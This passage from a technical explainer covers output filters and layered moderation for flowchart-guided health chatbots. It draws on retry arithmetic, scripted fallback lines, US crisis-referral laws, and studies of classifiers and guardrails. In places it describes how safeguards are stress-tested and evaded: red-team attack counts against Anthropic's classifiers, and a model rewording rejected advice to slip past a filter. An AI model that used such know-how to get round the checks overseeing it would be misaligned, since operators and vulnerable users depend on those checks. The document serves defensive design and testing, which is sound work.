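With *r* at 5%, one retry reduces the share of scripted lines from 5% to 0.25%, and the model writes only 1.05 drafts per turn on average. Two parallel candidates would give the same 0.25% but require two drafts on every turn.

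In practice, failures cluster on hard turns. When the user asks outright how many of her sister's pills to take, most drafts may break the rule on medicines. Suppose the filter rejects 1% of drafts on nine turns out of ten and 41% on the tenth. The average is still 5%, but retries help much less:

| Retries | Scripted lines if every turn has *r* = 5% | Scripted lines if failures cluster |
|---|---|---|
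| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 1.69% |
| 2 | 0.0125% | 0.69% |

The average of *r*² equals the square of the average *r* plus the variance of *r* across turns. With one retry, the simple formula therefore underestimates the share of scripted lines by exactly that variance, which is 1.44 percentage points here.

The in-car competition gives some idea of how strongly failures can cluster on the same tasks. AgentGuardUtil attempted 30 tasks three times each and succeeded in two thirds of its attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect AgentGuardUtil to fail about one task all three times, but it failed six. Each attempt was a whole conversation rather than a single draft, so the numbers don't carry over directly to retries within a turn.

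Failures can also cluster within a conversation. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models as assistants that use online tools, with three requests in each conversation. The best model resolved 69.6% of the requests. If its failures were independent, it would have resolved all three requests in about 34% of conversations, but it did so in 39.8%. If rejections cluster the same way, some users will see several scripted lines while most see none.

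Retries also give violations more chances to get through. Suppose every draft on a turn is bad and the filter misses 10% of bad drafts. With a single draft, the user sees a violation 10% of the time. If the program can try up to three drafts and sends the first one that passes, the user sees a violation 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

Retrying adds very few violations on ordinary turns. If 5% of drafts are bad and the filter misses a tenth of those, one retry raises the share of violations shown from 0.50% to 0.52%. Most of the risk comes from hard turns, which also use most of the retries. The 27% figure assumes the filter's misses are independent. It would be too high if the drafts were nearly identical, because the filter would tend to catch all of them or none. It could be too low if the model is told why each draft was rejected and rewords the same advice to avoid another rejection.

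The number of retries should depend on the rule. A breathing exercise offered too early does little harm if the filter misses it, so one retry is reasonable. If a draft suggests a dose, going straight to the scripted line is safer.

### Revision loops in practice

AgentGuardUtil sends the model a note listing the faults in its draft, then checks the revision. A second model reviews only the uncertain findings and can't overrule a fixed rule. Bouchekir and colleagues argue that a bad judgment by this second model can, at worst, cause a finding to be missed, but such a judgment could seemingly also confirm a mistaken finding and force a needless revision.

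For some rules, the note lists the exact missing actions, so the model only has to copy them. A chatbot's note could similarly list the reply types that the current step allows, which is more useful than just the word "rejected".

The revision loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds. Two checks could conflict and send a draft back and forth until the rounds run out, so the program drops any finding that would make the model restore actions it has already removed. If a revised draft still breaks a fixed rule when the loop ends, the program requests one last revision, optionally from a stronger model, and releases it without another check. A flowchart filter can more safely send a scripted line instead.

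| Result on 30 tasks, three tries each | AgentGuardUtil | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tries, out of 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Tasks with at least one success | 24 | 20 |
| Tasks with three successes | 16 | 15 |

Bouchekir and colleagues conclude that the checks improve individual tries but don't make the model more consistent from one try to the next. The results are consistent with this conclusion, although the samples are small and the last row differs by a single task. The system used about 362,000 tokens (pieces of text the model processes) per try, against 82,000 for the baseline. Revision is only one reason for the higher token use, since the system also translates the policy into rules and may sample several drafts.

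ToolTurns uses a simpler loop to check messages from a language model that plays the user, so it is closer to a training simulator than to a health chatbot. The same model writes, checks and fixes the messages. It looks for eleven kinds of fault, such as repeating an earlier message or ignoring what the assistant has just written. If it finds one, it rewrites the message once, and the program uses the new version without checking it again.

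The checker flagged 543 of 1,272 messages (42.7%), and the fixer changed 536 of them. A separate set of fixed rules counted 335 defects in the original messages and 197 in the revisions. By this count, 167 messages improved, 37 got worse and 332 stayed the same. However, the rules are fairly insensitive. When human annotators compared 120 pairs without knowing which version was the revision, they preferred the revision in 76, but the rules had detected a difference in only 47.

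The benefit depended heavily on the fault. The annotators preferred the revision in 26 of 34 pairs when the checker had reported that the original ignored the context, but in only 5 of 19 when it had reported wordiness, apparently because the fixer had cut content they valued. These groups are small, but the results suggest that a filter shouldn't reject drafts merely for being long. The 37 messages that got worse are a reason to check every rewrite, or at least to keep the original when its only fault is style.

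*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's customer-support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month and had to be designed to keep delays short. A large model looks up information and chooses what to do, in at most three steps, and a smaller model writes the reply. Automated checks then examine the reply's format, its references, any actions it offers and its wording on sensitive subjects.

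If the large model runs out of steps, makes an invalid request or receives contradictory information, a model writes a cautious fallback reply from whatever information is available. This differs from substituting a scripted line because no person wrote the text in advance and the triggers occur before the normal reply exists. The fallback still can't invent an action or bypass the rules that send safety-sensitive cases to people.

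The assistant logs what triggered each fallback. The log separates technical failures, such as timeouts, from cases where no suitable action existed, because different teams have to fix the two kinds of problem.

In live use, the median Airbnb reply took 4.8 seconds, and 90% arrived within 6.5 seconds. Writing the reply took a median of about 0.9 seconds, and the safety checks and display together took about 0.7. One retry would therefore add at most about 1.7 seconds to a typical reply, which is tolerable in text chat. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the fallback appears, so its effect on users is hard to judge.

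### Choosing the scripted line

The simplest method is to write one line for each state. The sleep chatbot would need five, each continuing the current step. These lines keep the conversation on course but can seem evasive. For example, if a user asks whether her sister's pills are safe, the chatbot might respond by asking how many nights a week she has trouble sleeping.

If the filter has one scripted line for each type of violation, a user who asks about medicines would read "I can't advise on medicines, but a pharmacist can." That answers her, but it doesn't ask the flowchart's question. The line can also be confusing, because the model's violation may have nothing to do with the user's message. If she had mentioned only sleeping badly and the model brought up pills, a refusal to discuss medicines would make no sense to her.

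A program can join the two kinds of scripted line by putting a short response to the violation before the question for the current step. With five steps and four types of violation, a person would have to write 20 lines to cover every pair, but only nine if the program combined them. Someone still has to read all 20 combinations, because two lines that make sense separately may sound odd together. The program should also use the refusal only when the user raised the subject, which it can check using the label on the user's message.

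Writers can also supply several versions of each line for the program to rotate, so that a second rejection at the same step doesn't produce the same sentence. The program has to track which versions the user has already seen, since a random choice from three will repeat the previous one a third of the time. In the ToolTurns comparison, annotators preferred the revised message in 13 of 17 pairs when the checker had flagged repetition. When it had flagged only a formulaic sentence pattern, they preferred the revision in 27 of 47, which could easily be chance. This suggests that avoiding repetition matters more than disguising a stock phrase, though the messages came from simulated users rather than an assistant.

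### Keeping the state and history correct

A scripted line is a step in the conversation, so the program has to update the state to match it. Instead of the breathing exercise, the user read that the chatbot needed to ask about her safety. Suppose she answers, "OK, go ahead." If the program still records the conversation as being at the second step, the model may ask how many nights a week she lies awake, even though she agreed to questions about her safety.

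The developer can prevent this by storing the consequences of each line along with its text:

```
when: step is ask, and the draft contained an exercise
show: "Thank you for telling me. Before we try anything,
       I need to ask a few questions about your safety."
record: screening introduced
next step: screen
still missing: nights per week
use at most: once
```

The entry for missing facts exists because the flowchart normally requires the chatbot to get the number of nights before it starts the screening. The designer must either let the chatbot ask for the number later or choose a scripted line that asks for it now. If the conversation moved on without a record of the missing number, the chatbot would teach an exercise without information about how bad the problem is.

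The limit on how often a scripted line can be used prevents loops. If a line leaves the state unchanged and asks nothing new, the model gets almost the same input on the next turn. It may then write a similar bad draft, which the filter will replace with the same line. Tessa's crisis module, which used no language model, trapped a user in a similar loop. After two substitutions in a row, the program could end the step, offer a menu of choices or hand the conversation over to a person.

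If a scripted line announces a transfer to a human agent, the system must also start the transfer. In Airbnb's earlier assistant, a single model chose the action and wrote the reply, so it could write that an agent would help without transferring the user. In the new version, a transfer is a separate action that the smaller model can't trigger through its wording. In a live trial, the share of replies that offered a human agent fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while the rate of actual transfers fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. This suggests that many of the earlier offers had not led to a transfer.

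If the program stores the wrong reply in the transcript it sends to the model, that one error can cause a series of further rejections. The model typically has no other record of earlier turns. For example, the transcript might contain a rejected breathing exercise instead of the scripted line that replaced it. When the user writes "OK, go ahead", the model treats this as agreement to the exercise and begins counting breaths. The filter correctly rejects this draft too, and the user sees another scripted line although she has done nothing unusual.

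The transcript should contain what the user read, as it did in the chatbots by Xu and colleagues. During regeneration, the model may need its rejected draft and the reason it was rejected, but the program can remove both when the turn ends and keep them in a log for the developer. For a related reason, Gholami and colleagues keep two records, one with the assistant's tool calls and their results and another with only the visible conversation. The model that plays the user receives only the visible conversation, so it can't react to something a real user would never have seen.

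### When fixed wording is the aim

Some messages are better scripted, even when the chatbot's draft is good. A notice that the user is talking to a machine should be hard to misread. In a screening questionnaire, researchers may have tested the exact wording, and a paraphrase would make the answers less comparable. A crisis referral has to give the right telephone number every time, and clinicians and lawyers can approve a scripted referral in advance.

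California and New York both require crisis referrals from companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, bars an operator from running such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it issued. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

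New York has a similar rule in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Individuals can't sue under it, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

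Neither state prescribes the referral's wording, so a model could write it. But a fixed text is safer because it lets the operator show exactly what users saw and simplifies California's yearly count.

In both states, the duty to refer depends on what the user writes, regardless of what the model drafts. For example, a user of the sleep chatbot might write that it would be easier not to wake up, and the model might draft, "I'm sorry tonight is so hard. How long have you felt this way?" An output filter could pass this reply because it breaks no content rule and asks a relevant question, and the user would see no referral. The program therefore also needs an input filter that can move the conversation to a point in the flowchart where the scripted referral is mandatory, with or without a generated reply. Checking drafts helps meet California's other requirement, that the chatbot not produce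 harmful content about suicide.

These laws don't cover every chatbot. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and it excludes bots used only for customer service. New York also excludes systems that a business uses only for customer service, as the business association EACCNY explains. The sleep chatbot is a borderline case. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out that a system can meet California's definition even if nobody designed it for companionship, as long as it can recall past conversations and meet social needs when a user asks it to.

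California has since added stricter rules for children in Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026. The referral duty for all users remains in place. From July 2027, if an operator that admits children finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A scripted line alone would not satisfy this, because the program has to send the notification or provide the connection. New York's newer law for under-18s, in force from January 2027, mainly concerns content. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bans twelve categories of chatbot behaviour, including encouragement of self-harm.

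Another California bill would have gone much further in dictating the reply. Its text appears in *AB 1988* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy. After a user's first credible expression of intent to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have had to acknowledge their distress without judgment, encourage them to seek human support, and tell them that many people feel relief after a short talk with a trained counsellor. After another such expression within 72 hours, it would have had to stop generating replies until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. By early July 2026, the bill had passed the Assembly but not the Senate, and its author had cancelled three committee hearings.

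Such a pause would make false alarms more harmful. A user who wrote that negative talk about her body was "only hurting myself", as one Tessa user did, could lose access to the chatbot until a moderator read her messages. The bill tried to reduce that risk by requiring operators to consider a statement's context and not rely on keywords alone.

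## How does the flowchart check fit with other moderation layers?

A flowchart check is rarely the only safeguard. The model has its instructions and safety training, the company that hosts it may run a content filter, and the developer can check users' messages and have people read the logs. Each layer works from different information, so adding one may catch a new kind of error, but it may also repeat a check that another layer already makes.

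### One message through the stack

Suppose the sleep chatbot has reached its second step, and the user writes: "Awake till four again. I'm down to the last two of my sister's pills. Can you give me something to try tonight?"

The input filter runs first and checks the message for signs of danger, personal data such as phone numbers, and subjects the chatbot doesn't cover. It detects a mention of medicine but no sign of a crisis, and lets the message through.

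The model then receives the message along with the developer's prompt, which forbids advice on medicines and any exercise before the screening. Models usually follow such instructions. Safety training also makes models refuse some requests regardless of the prompt, but it doesn't apply here because models aren't trained to refuse help with insomnia.

The model drafts, "I'm sorry you had another night like that. Tonight, try tensing each muscle for five seconds and then letting it go." This follows one instruction but breaks the other. The provider's content filter, which covers many different services, checks for severe harms such as help with weapons and finds none. The flowchart check detects an exercise, which the table doesn't permit at the second step, and replaces the draft with the line that introduces the safety questions.

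A week later, a staff member reads the conversation and notices that the user was about to run out of a medicine she had been taking, and that the chatbot never returned to the subject. None of the automatic layers had flagged this. The reviewer is too late to help her that night but can add a question about running out of medicine to the flowchart.

| Layer | What it works on | What it is placed to catch | What it tends to miss |
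|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | the user's message | crises, personal data, requests outside the service | bad replies to harmless messages |
| Instructions in the prompt | the model's writing | ordinary mistakes, before they happen | rules the model overlooks |
| The model's own refusals | the model's writing | plainly harmful requests | rules particular to one service |
| Provider's content filter | messages, replies or both | severe harms common to all services | rules particular to one service |
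| Flowchart check | the draft and the state | replies at the wrong step, breaches of the service's rules | bad advice of a permitted type |
| Later review by people | the whole conversation | omissions, patterns, faulty rules | anything that needs a response at once |

### Faults that only the flowchart check detects

The muscle exercise is wrong only because the screening hasn't happened yet. A farewell halfway through the screening is also wrong because of its timing. The other automatic checks in this stack look for content that would be wrong at any step. A second language model with the whole transcript might also notice the missing screening, but it would have to infer the current step from the text, while the flowchart program already records it.

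The flowchart check can also miss bad advice. After a screening that finds no problems, the table permits exercises, so a draft that tells the user to hold her breath for two minutes passes because it counts as an exercise. A content rule or another layer has to catch it.

Omissions are harder for every layer to catch. In *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, Levonian and Henkel (2024) describe a chat they added to Rori, a maths tutor for students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, led each student through several phases of a conversation about how practice improves ability. A list of curse words and OpenAI's moderation model, which scores text from 0 to 1 for categories such as harassment and self-harm, checked both the students' and the model's messages. If a message was mildly objectionable, the program removed it from the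 model's prompt and asked the student for a more suitable one. If a message was seriously worrying, the program ended the conversation with a prewritten notice that a person would look at it, and alerted staff.

Over eleven weeks in 2024, 8,168 students used the chat. The program flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 messages. None of the flagged messages came from the model, whose messages scored at most 0.044. The only high-risk alarm was a mistake. A student had used violent language that deserved a correction but gave no sign of self-harm.

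Levonian and Henkel then examined 48 conversations in which a message had scored at least 0.1 without triggering the filter. In 40 of them, a student had written something that called for caution or correction. The model responded suitably in 37 and ignored the problem or equivocated in 3. A content filter on the reply doesn't help with those three, because the problem is what the reply left out.

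The acceptance condition for the sleep chatbot would miss such faults too, since it only bans reply types. A draft that offers sympathy and nothing else satisfies it at every step that permits an acknowledgement. The designer can fix this with a second list, *R*(*q*, *m*), of reply types that the draft must contain. The flowchart part of the condition becomes

*R*(*q*, *m*) ⊆ *τ*(*d*) ⊆ *P*(*q*, *m*).

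At the second step, *R* might contain a question about the problem. In a tutor like Rori, it might contain a correction whenever the input filter marks the student's message as mildly objectionable. Rori itself had no such check because its phases existed only in the model's prompt.

### The arithmetic of stacking

Suppose any of three layers can reject a reply, and each misses 10% of bad replies and falsely rejects 2% of good ones. If their errors are independent, 0.1³ = 0.1% of bad replies get past all three, and the layers together reject 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of good replies.

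When bad drafts are rare, the second figure matters more than it seems. If 100 of 10,000 drafts are bad, the three layers would on average let through 0.1 bad drafts and block 582 good ones, so about 85% of rejections would be false.

It is optimistic to assume that the layers fail independently. If all three miss exactly the same replies, together they still miss 10%. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose that 90% of bad replies are obvious, and each layer misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are subtle, and each layer misses 82% of those. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but the three together miss 5.5%, which is 55 times the independent estimate. Overlap reduces the number of good replies rejected. If each layer falsely rejects 2% of them, the combined rate ranges from 2% with complete overlap to 6% with none.

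A developer can also require agreement before a rejection. With independent errors, the same three layers would give these results:

| A reply fails if | Bad replies missed | Good replies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| any layer rejects it | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| at least two layers reject it | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| all three layers reject it | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Voting makes sense only among layers that check for the same fault. If the layers voted on the muscle exercise, the others would always outvote the flowchart check, because the exercise contains nothing they check for.

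*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much the errors of real filters overlap. It compared several detectors at the AI company Anthropic that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two were separate language models of different sizes, trained to classify text. The third was a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. On prompts from people trying to defeat the safeguards, the two classifiers' scores were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better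 than they should, though equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

All three detectors had learned from similar examples, so the probe's advantage probably came from its different source of information. A flowchart check should have a similar advantage, because it uses a state that the other layers lack. It loses that advantage if the same language model labels messages for several layers. If that model misreads the earlier user's remark about not waking up as a denial, the input filter and the transition function will both get the wrong label.

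### What an output check adds to an input check

The fullest recent measurement is in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, November 2026). Jev is a model that answers a developer's question with a probability instead of text. The researchers used it to guard Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from 2024, on 720 prompts labeled harmful in two standard test sets and 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

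In the simpler set-up, the program blocked any prompt to which Jev gave a probability of harm of at least 0.5. In the tiered set-up, the program blocked prompts at 0.9 or above and let the model answer freely below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model wrote a reply, and the program showed it only if Jev put the reply's own probability of harm below 0.5. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also worked out from their records what the tiers would have done without this output review.

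| Set-up | Harmful-labelled prompts answered, of 720 | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 |
| Input filter alone | 17 | 27 |
| Tiers without output review | 47 | 4 |
| Tiers with output review | 40 | 10 |

The input filter accounts for the entire fall from 527 to 17, since that set-up had no output check. The filter also led to 24 more refusals of harmless prompts, including the question "What is suicide?" In the tiered set-up, the input thresholds prevented 480 answers and the output review prevented 7 more. The review also blocked 6 replies to harmless prompts. One of the researchers read all 13 blocked replies and judged 7 harmful and 6 safe.

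The output review received only the 79 replies to prompts that Jev had found ambiguous, which made its task difficult. It blocked 7 of 36 replies to harmful-labelled prompts (19%) and 6 of 43 replies to harmless ones (14%). It therefore barely distinguished between the two groups, though some of the 36 replies may have been harmless despite the prompt's label. The output check in the older NeMo Guardrails test had more material to check and helped more.

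Jev also judged each reply without the question that prompted it. Cunningham and colleagues found that this context helps. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against a single classifier that read the reply together with the question. The second rate is less than half the first, but both counts are small and the two systems protected different models.

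Tuning the thresholds helped the Jev system as much as adding a layer did. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari allowed each set-up to refuse 4% of harmless prompts, the original tiers answered 5.6% of the harmful-labelled prompts, a retuned input filter answered 4.6%, and retuned tiers answered 3.9%. The tiers lost their small advantage over the input filter when the researchers tuned the thresholds on 60% of the prompts, with a 10% limit on harmless refusals, and tested them on the rest. Both set-ups then answered 2.8% of harmful-labelled prompts and refused 14% of harmless ones, and the tuned tiers no longer used output review.

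"Answered" here means only that the program showed a reply it didn't recognise as a refusal. In a sample of 40 such replies from the unfiltered model, 34 were harmful. A current model would also refuse far more by itself, leaving less for any filter to do.

For a flowchart filter, the larger limitation is that each test consisted of a single prompt. Harmful requests are usually recognizable from the request itself, so an input filter can catch most of them. But when the sleep chatbot offers an exercise too early, it is replying to an innocent message, and no input threshold would prevent that without also blocking people who want help with their sleep.

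After the Tessa incident, Reddy and Reddy proposed middleware and tested it on a narrower problem, dieting advice to people with eating disorders. One component searches the user's message for terms such as calorie targets. Another, a judge model, checks the draft reply before the user sees it. The design fails closed, so unless every check clearly returns "safe", the program withholds the reply and either sends a standard refusal or passes the case to a person.

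A strict system prompt alone blocked 11 of 50 unsafe prompts that another model had written for the test, and the keyword filter blocked 26. A judge that checked the user's message blocked 47 according to the paper's text and 50 according to its table. A judge that checked the draft reply blocked all 50. So did a variant that used fewer tokens, in which one call to the model produces an answer followed by a verdict on it, and the program discards the answer if the verdict is bad. This variant used 1.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected model, while a stack of four safeguards that also blocked all 50 used 4.8 times as many.

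Reddy and Reddy conclude that stacking filters is unnecessary, but their test can't establish this. A single filter blocked all 50 unsafe prompts, so a stack couldn't have scored higher. A filter that misses 6% of unsafe prompts would still block all 50 about one time in twenty. They also don't report how often the filter rejected safe prompts, though the test set included 50, and a filter that rejected everything would have scored just as well. The same small model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote the replies and judged them, although Reddy and Reddy advise using a judge from a different model family so that the two are less likely to fail together.

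### Health chatbots that sort the user's message

Two recent health chatbots rely mainly on sorting questions before anyone sees an answer.

Suzy, a chatbot that supports people recovering from substance use, began as a menu of scripted replies and later gained a language model. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety router that checks each message. Suzy answers a risky message with a scripted safety notice that explains how to reach human help, and an ambiguous one with a clarifying question. All other messages go to its ordinary functions, such as preparing for an appointment.

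The clarifying question is an attractive way to handle uncertain cases because it lets Suzy get more information, whereas Jev's middle tier had to rely on the text it already had. The sleep chatbot could respond to "it would be easier not to wake up" by asking directly about suicidal thoughts, instead of classifying the remark either way.

Suzy's developers first used a general-purpose router to decide whether the safety notice should appear, but its decisions didn't match those of their experts closely enough. They then trained a dedicated model on the judgments of four experts, who each marked 50 different messages "yes", "no" or "maybe". Comulada and colleagues give no error rate for this model, and they describe no filter on the language model's replies. Suzy's usability score of 93, against a benchmark of 68, came from eight patients who used the older scripted version. Only experts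 had tested the version with the language model.

In *SafeGenChat*, Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues present a chatbot that answers questions about HIV and checks its drafts. The program first rates the risk of the question using a list of keywords, such as "medication", which makes the risk high. The riskiest questions go straight to a rule-based component, which gives a verified answer or declines to answer. For the others, the program considers the model's confidence in its draft, its past record and the risk of the question and draft together. If a verified answer exists, the program also compares the draft with it, and shows the verified answer instead if the similarity is below 0.6. This resembles the flowchart filter's substitution, except that the scripted text depends on the question rather than the step of the conversation. If no verified answer exists, the program treats the draft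 as correct, so the check is weakest where nobody has prepared an answer.

Aydin and colleagues haven't tested the chatbot with users, but they ran Granite Guardian, a general classifier for harmful content, on 47 question-and-answer pairs about HIV from the United Nations programme UNAIDS, which they treat as safe. It flagged 2 of the questions when checked alone and 3 of the full pairs, with one case in common. A service that ran both checks would therefore have blocked 4 of the 47 exchanges, or 8.5%. The classifier labelled one of these unethical, an exchange about whether two people who both live with HIV can safely have unprotected sex with each other.

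A provider's general content filter might flag the sleep chatbot's questions about suicidal thoughts or a user's honest answers. The numbers are tiny, but the problem is likely to affect any health service that uses such a filter. The developer should test the filter on both the questions and the answers, and the flowchart needs a scripted line for turns when the provider returns no draft.

### GOV.UK Chat

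The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions about public services from official guidance. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the system from October 2025, a program first rejects any question that contains patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers or card numbers. A language model then checks for attempts to misuse the system. Next, a router picks a way of responding from a fixed set, depending on whether the message is, say, a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

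After the model writes an answer, a second call to a language model checks it against a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric. In the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the verdict is "False" if the answer is fine, or "True" with the numbers of the rules it broke. Live monitoring later flags doubtful cases for people to review.

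The developers added the output check in July 2024 because test attacks had exposed problems they didn't believe better prompting could solve. Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) compares using a separate model call for each rule with using one call for all of them. Separate calls would have made the verdicts easier to trace, but a single call was faster and cheaper and had performed well in tests. If an answer failed the check, the user would see one standard message. The developers worried most about false rejections and were willing to accept some missed violations while the pilot was closed to the public.

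In two later pilots, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions, and 508 of their messages were attempts to make the chatbot produce something inappropriate. The safeguards stopped all 508, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). This is a good result for the stack as a whole, but it doesn't measure each layer's contribution, and the total can include only detected attempts. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Some of the remaining 12% were too ambiguous to answer with confidence, so not all of them were false rejections.

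GOV.UK Chat has no flowchart that requires one topic before another, and a service with one would need to run its checks in a different order. It is reasonable to reject a tax question because it contains a phone number. But if a user of the sleep chatbot writes that she doesn't want to wake up and gives her sister's number, a notice about personal data would be a terrible reply, so the crisis check has to run first.

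Rori removes objectionable messages from the prompt, which could cause a similar failure. If a user swears while admitting that she nods off at the wheel, and the program discards her message before updating the state, the flowchart won't record the danger. The transition function should therefore use the original message, even when another layer withholds it from the model.

### Checking a reply while the model writes it

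Any moderation layer that has to check a complete draft delays the chatbot's reply. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and participants in its tests were more satisfied when the developers simulated faster answers. Participants also liked seeing the first words before the model had finished. But the Government Digital Service notes that doing this would require redesigning some of the safeguards, because the chatbot currently shows an answer only after it has passed them all.

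Anthropic's classifiers are built for replies that appear piece by piece. A probe monitors every exchange as the model writes. If its score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier examines both sides of the conversation, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores. A false alarm from the probe therefore triggers a little extra computation instead of a refusal, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this escalation to referring a doubtful request to a manager.

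Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which cleared more than 99% of those cases. Overall, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, while the first version of the classifiers had refused 0.38%. The new version adds only about 1% to the computation required. In 1,736 hours of deliberate attacks, testers found one serious weakness.

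A health chatbot could use the same two stages. A lightweight check could screen every draft for anything resembling medical advice, and a slower model could judge only the flagged drafts. The low refusal rate might not carry over, because very few of Claude's users ask about weapons, while many people with insomnia will ask about pills.

Displaying a reply as it is written suits a flowchart filter less well than Anthropic's system, which can stop a reply partway through. A filter that substitutes a scripted line has to act before the user reads the draft, or she will see half an exercise followed by a sentence that ignores it. The program could release one checked sentence at a time, so that "I'm sorry you had another night like that" appears while the model is still writing the next sentence. If the filter then rejects the muscle exercise, the scripted line has to follow naturally from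 the sentence she has already read. Checking each sentence separately works for bans on reply types, but the program can't check whether a required question is missing until the model has finished.

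## How are these filters tested, and what can a test show?

A developer can verify a filter's table by trying every entry, but can only estimate how often the program misreads free text. Testing the fixed parts first makes sense because those tests take little effort and are conclusive. Real conversations are best reviewed last because they take longest, but they contain mistakes nobody thought to look for.

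### Testing each rule

A unit test gives one part of a program a fixed input and compares the result with the answer the developer expects. For the sleep chatbot's rule on medicines, each test is a draft with a verdict:

| Draft | The medicine rule should |
|---|---|
| "Half a pill won't hurt." | reject |
| "One of hers should be fine." | reject |
| "A lower pillow might help." | pass |
| "I can't advise on medicines, but a pharmacist can." | pass |

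The most useful tests are pairs of drafts that look alike but need different verdicts, or look different but need the same one. A word list that bans "pill", for example, gets some of these drafts wrong. A test can also use one of the chatbot's own scripted lines as a draft. A person has already approved those lines, so a content rule that rejects one is probably too strict.

In *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women*, McGee, Parsons and colleagues took a similar approach with an educational chatbot in the Flo health app. For each of 44 rules, they wrote three pairs of replies. Each pair had one good reply and one bad reply, with a reason for each label.

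A table lookup gives the same result every time, but a test that involves a language model may pass on one run and fail on the next. Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, plan to run each test five times to detect this inconsistency. Five runs will reliably find only the worst cases, because a test that passes 90% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five.

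They also plan to measure how thorough the tests are with mutation testing. A program introduces one small defect into the chatbot, runs all the tests, and repeats this with other defects. The score is the share of defects that the tests detect. In the sleep chatbot, for example, the developer could delete the condition that allows an exercise only after a clear screening. If every test still passes, nobody has tested that condition.

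### Covering every step and transition

The sleep chatbot has five steps, three screening outcomes and eleven reply types, including "other", so the table has 165 entries. A program can check all of them in well under a second. The table should allow exercises in exactly one of the 15 combinations of step and outcome.

Transitions need their own tests. A conversation in which the screening finds nothing worrying visits all five steps, so state coverage would be 100%. But it never goes directly from the screening to the end, the route for someone who has suicidal thoughts. The developer needs at least one test conversation for every arrow in the flowchart, including arrows that lead back to the same step.

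*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that use tools and delegate tasks. A small change to a workflow can remove a restriction without causing an immediate failure, so a good overall success rate is weak evidence that the restriction still works. The paper proposes drawing the workflow as a graph and generating a test scenario for each part.

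AgentEval, the tool in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), builds its graph from recorded conversations. Such a graph leaves out any route that no recorded conversation took. For each activity, AgentEval tests what the agent does when the information it needs is missing or altered. For each transition, it tests how the agent responds when a user skips a step or answers ambiguously. The developer of a flowchart filter already has the complete graph and can use just these two kinds of test.

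At each step of the flowchart, the developer should also feed the filter a draft it must reject, then check which scripted line appears, what the program records, and whether the model's transcript contains that line instead of the draft. Otherwise, the code that handles a rejection at that step will go untested until the first real rejection.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Once the table works, the team still has to test how well the program interprets the chatbot's draft replies. They collect drafts, have people label each one good or bad, and compare the labels with the filter's results.

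Suppose that 10 of 1,000 drafts are bad, and that the filter catches 90% of bad drafts and passes 95% of good ones:

| | Filter rejects | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good drafts | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad drafts that the filter rejects, here 90%. Specificity is the share of good drafts that it passes, here 95%. Precision is the share of rejections that are correct, here 9 of about 59, or about 15%.

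Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of this filter. The filter's accuracy is 95%, but one that passed every reply would score 99%.

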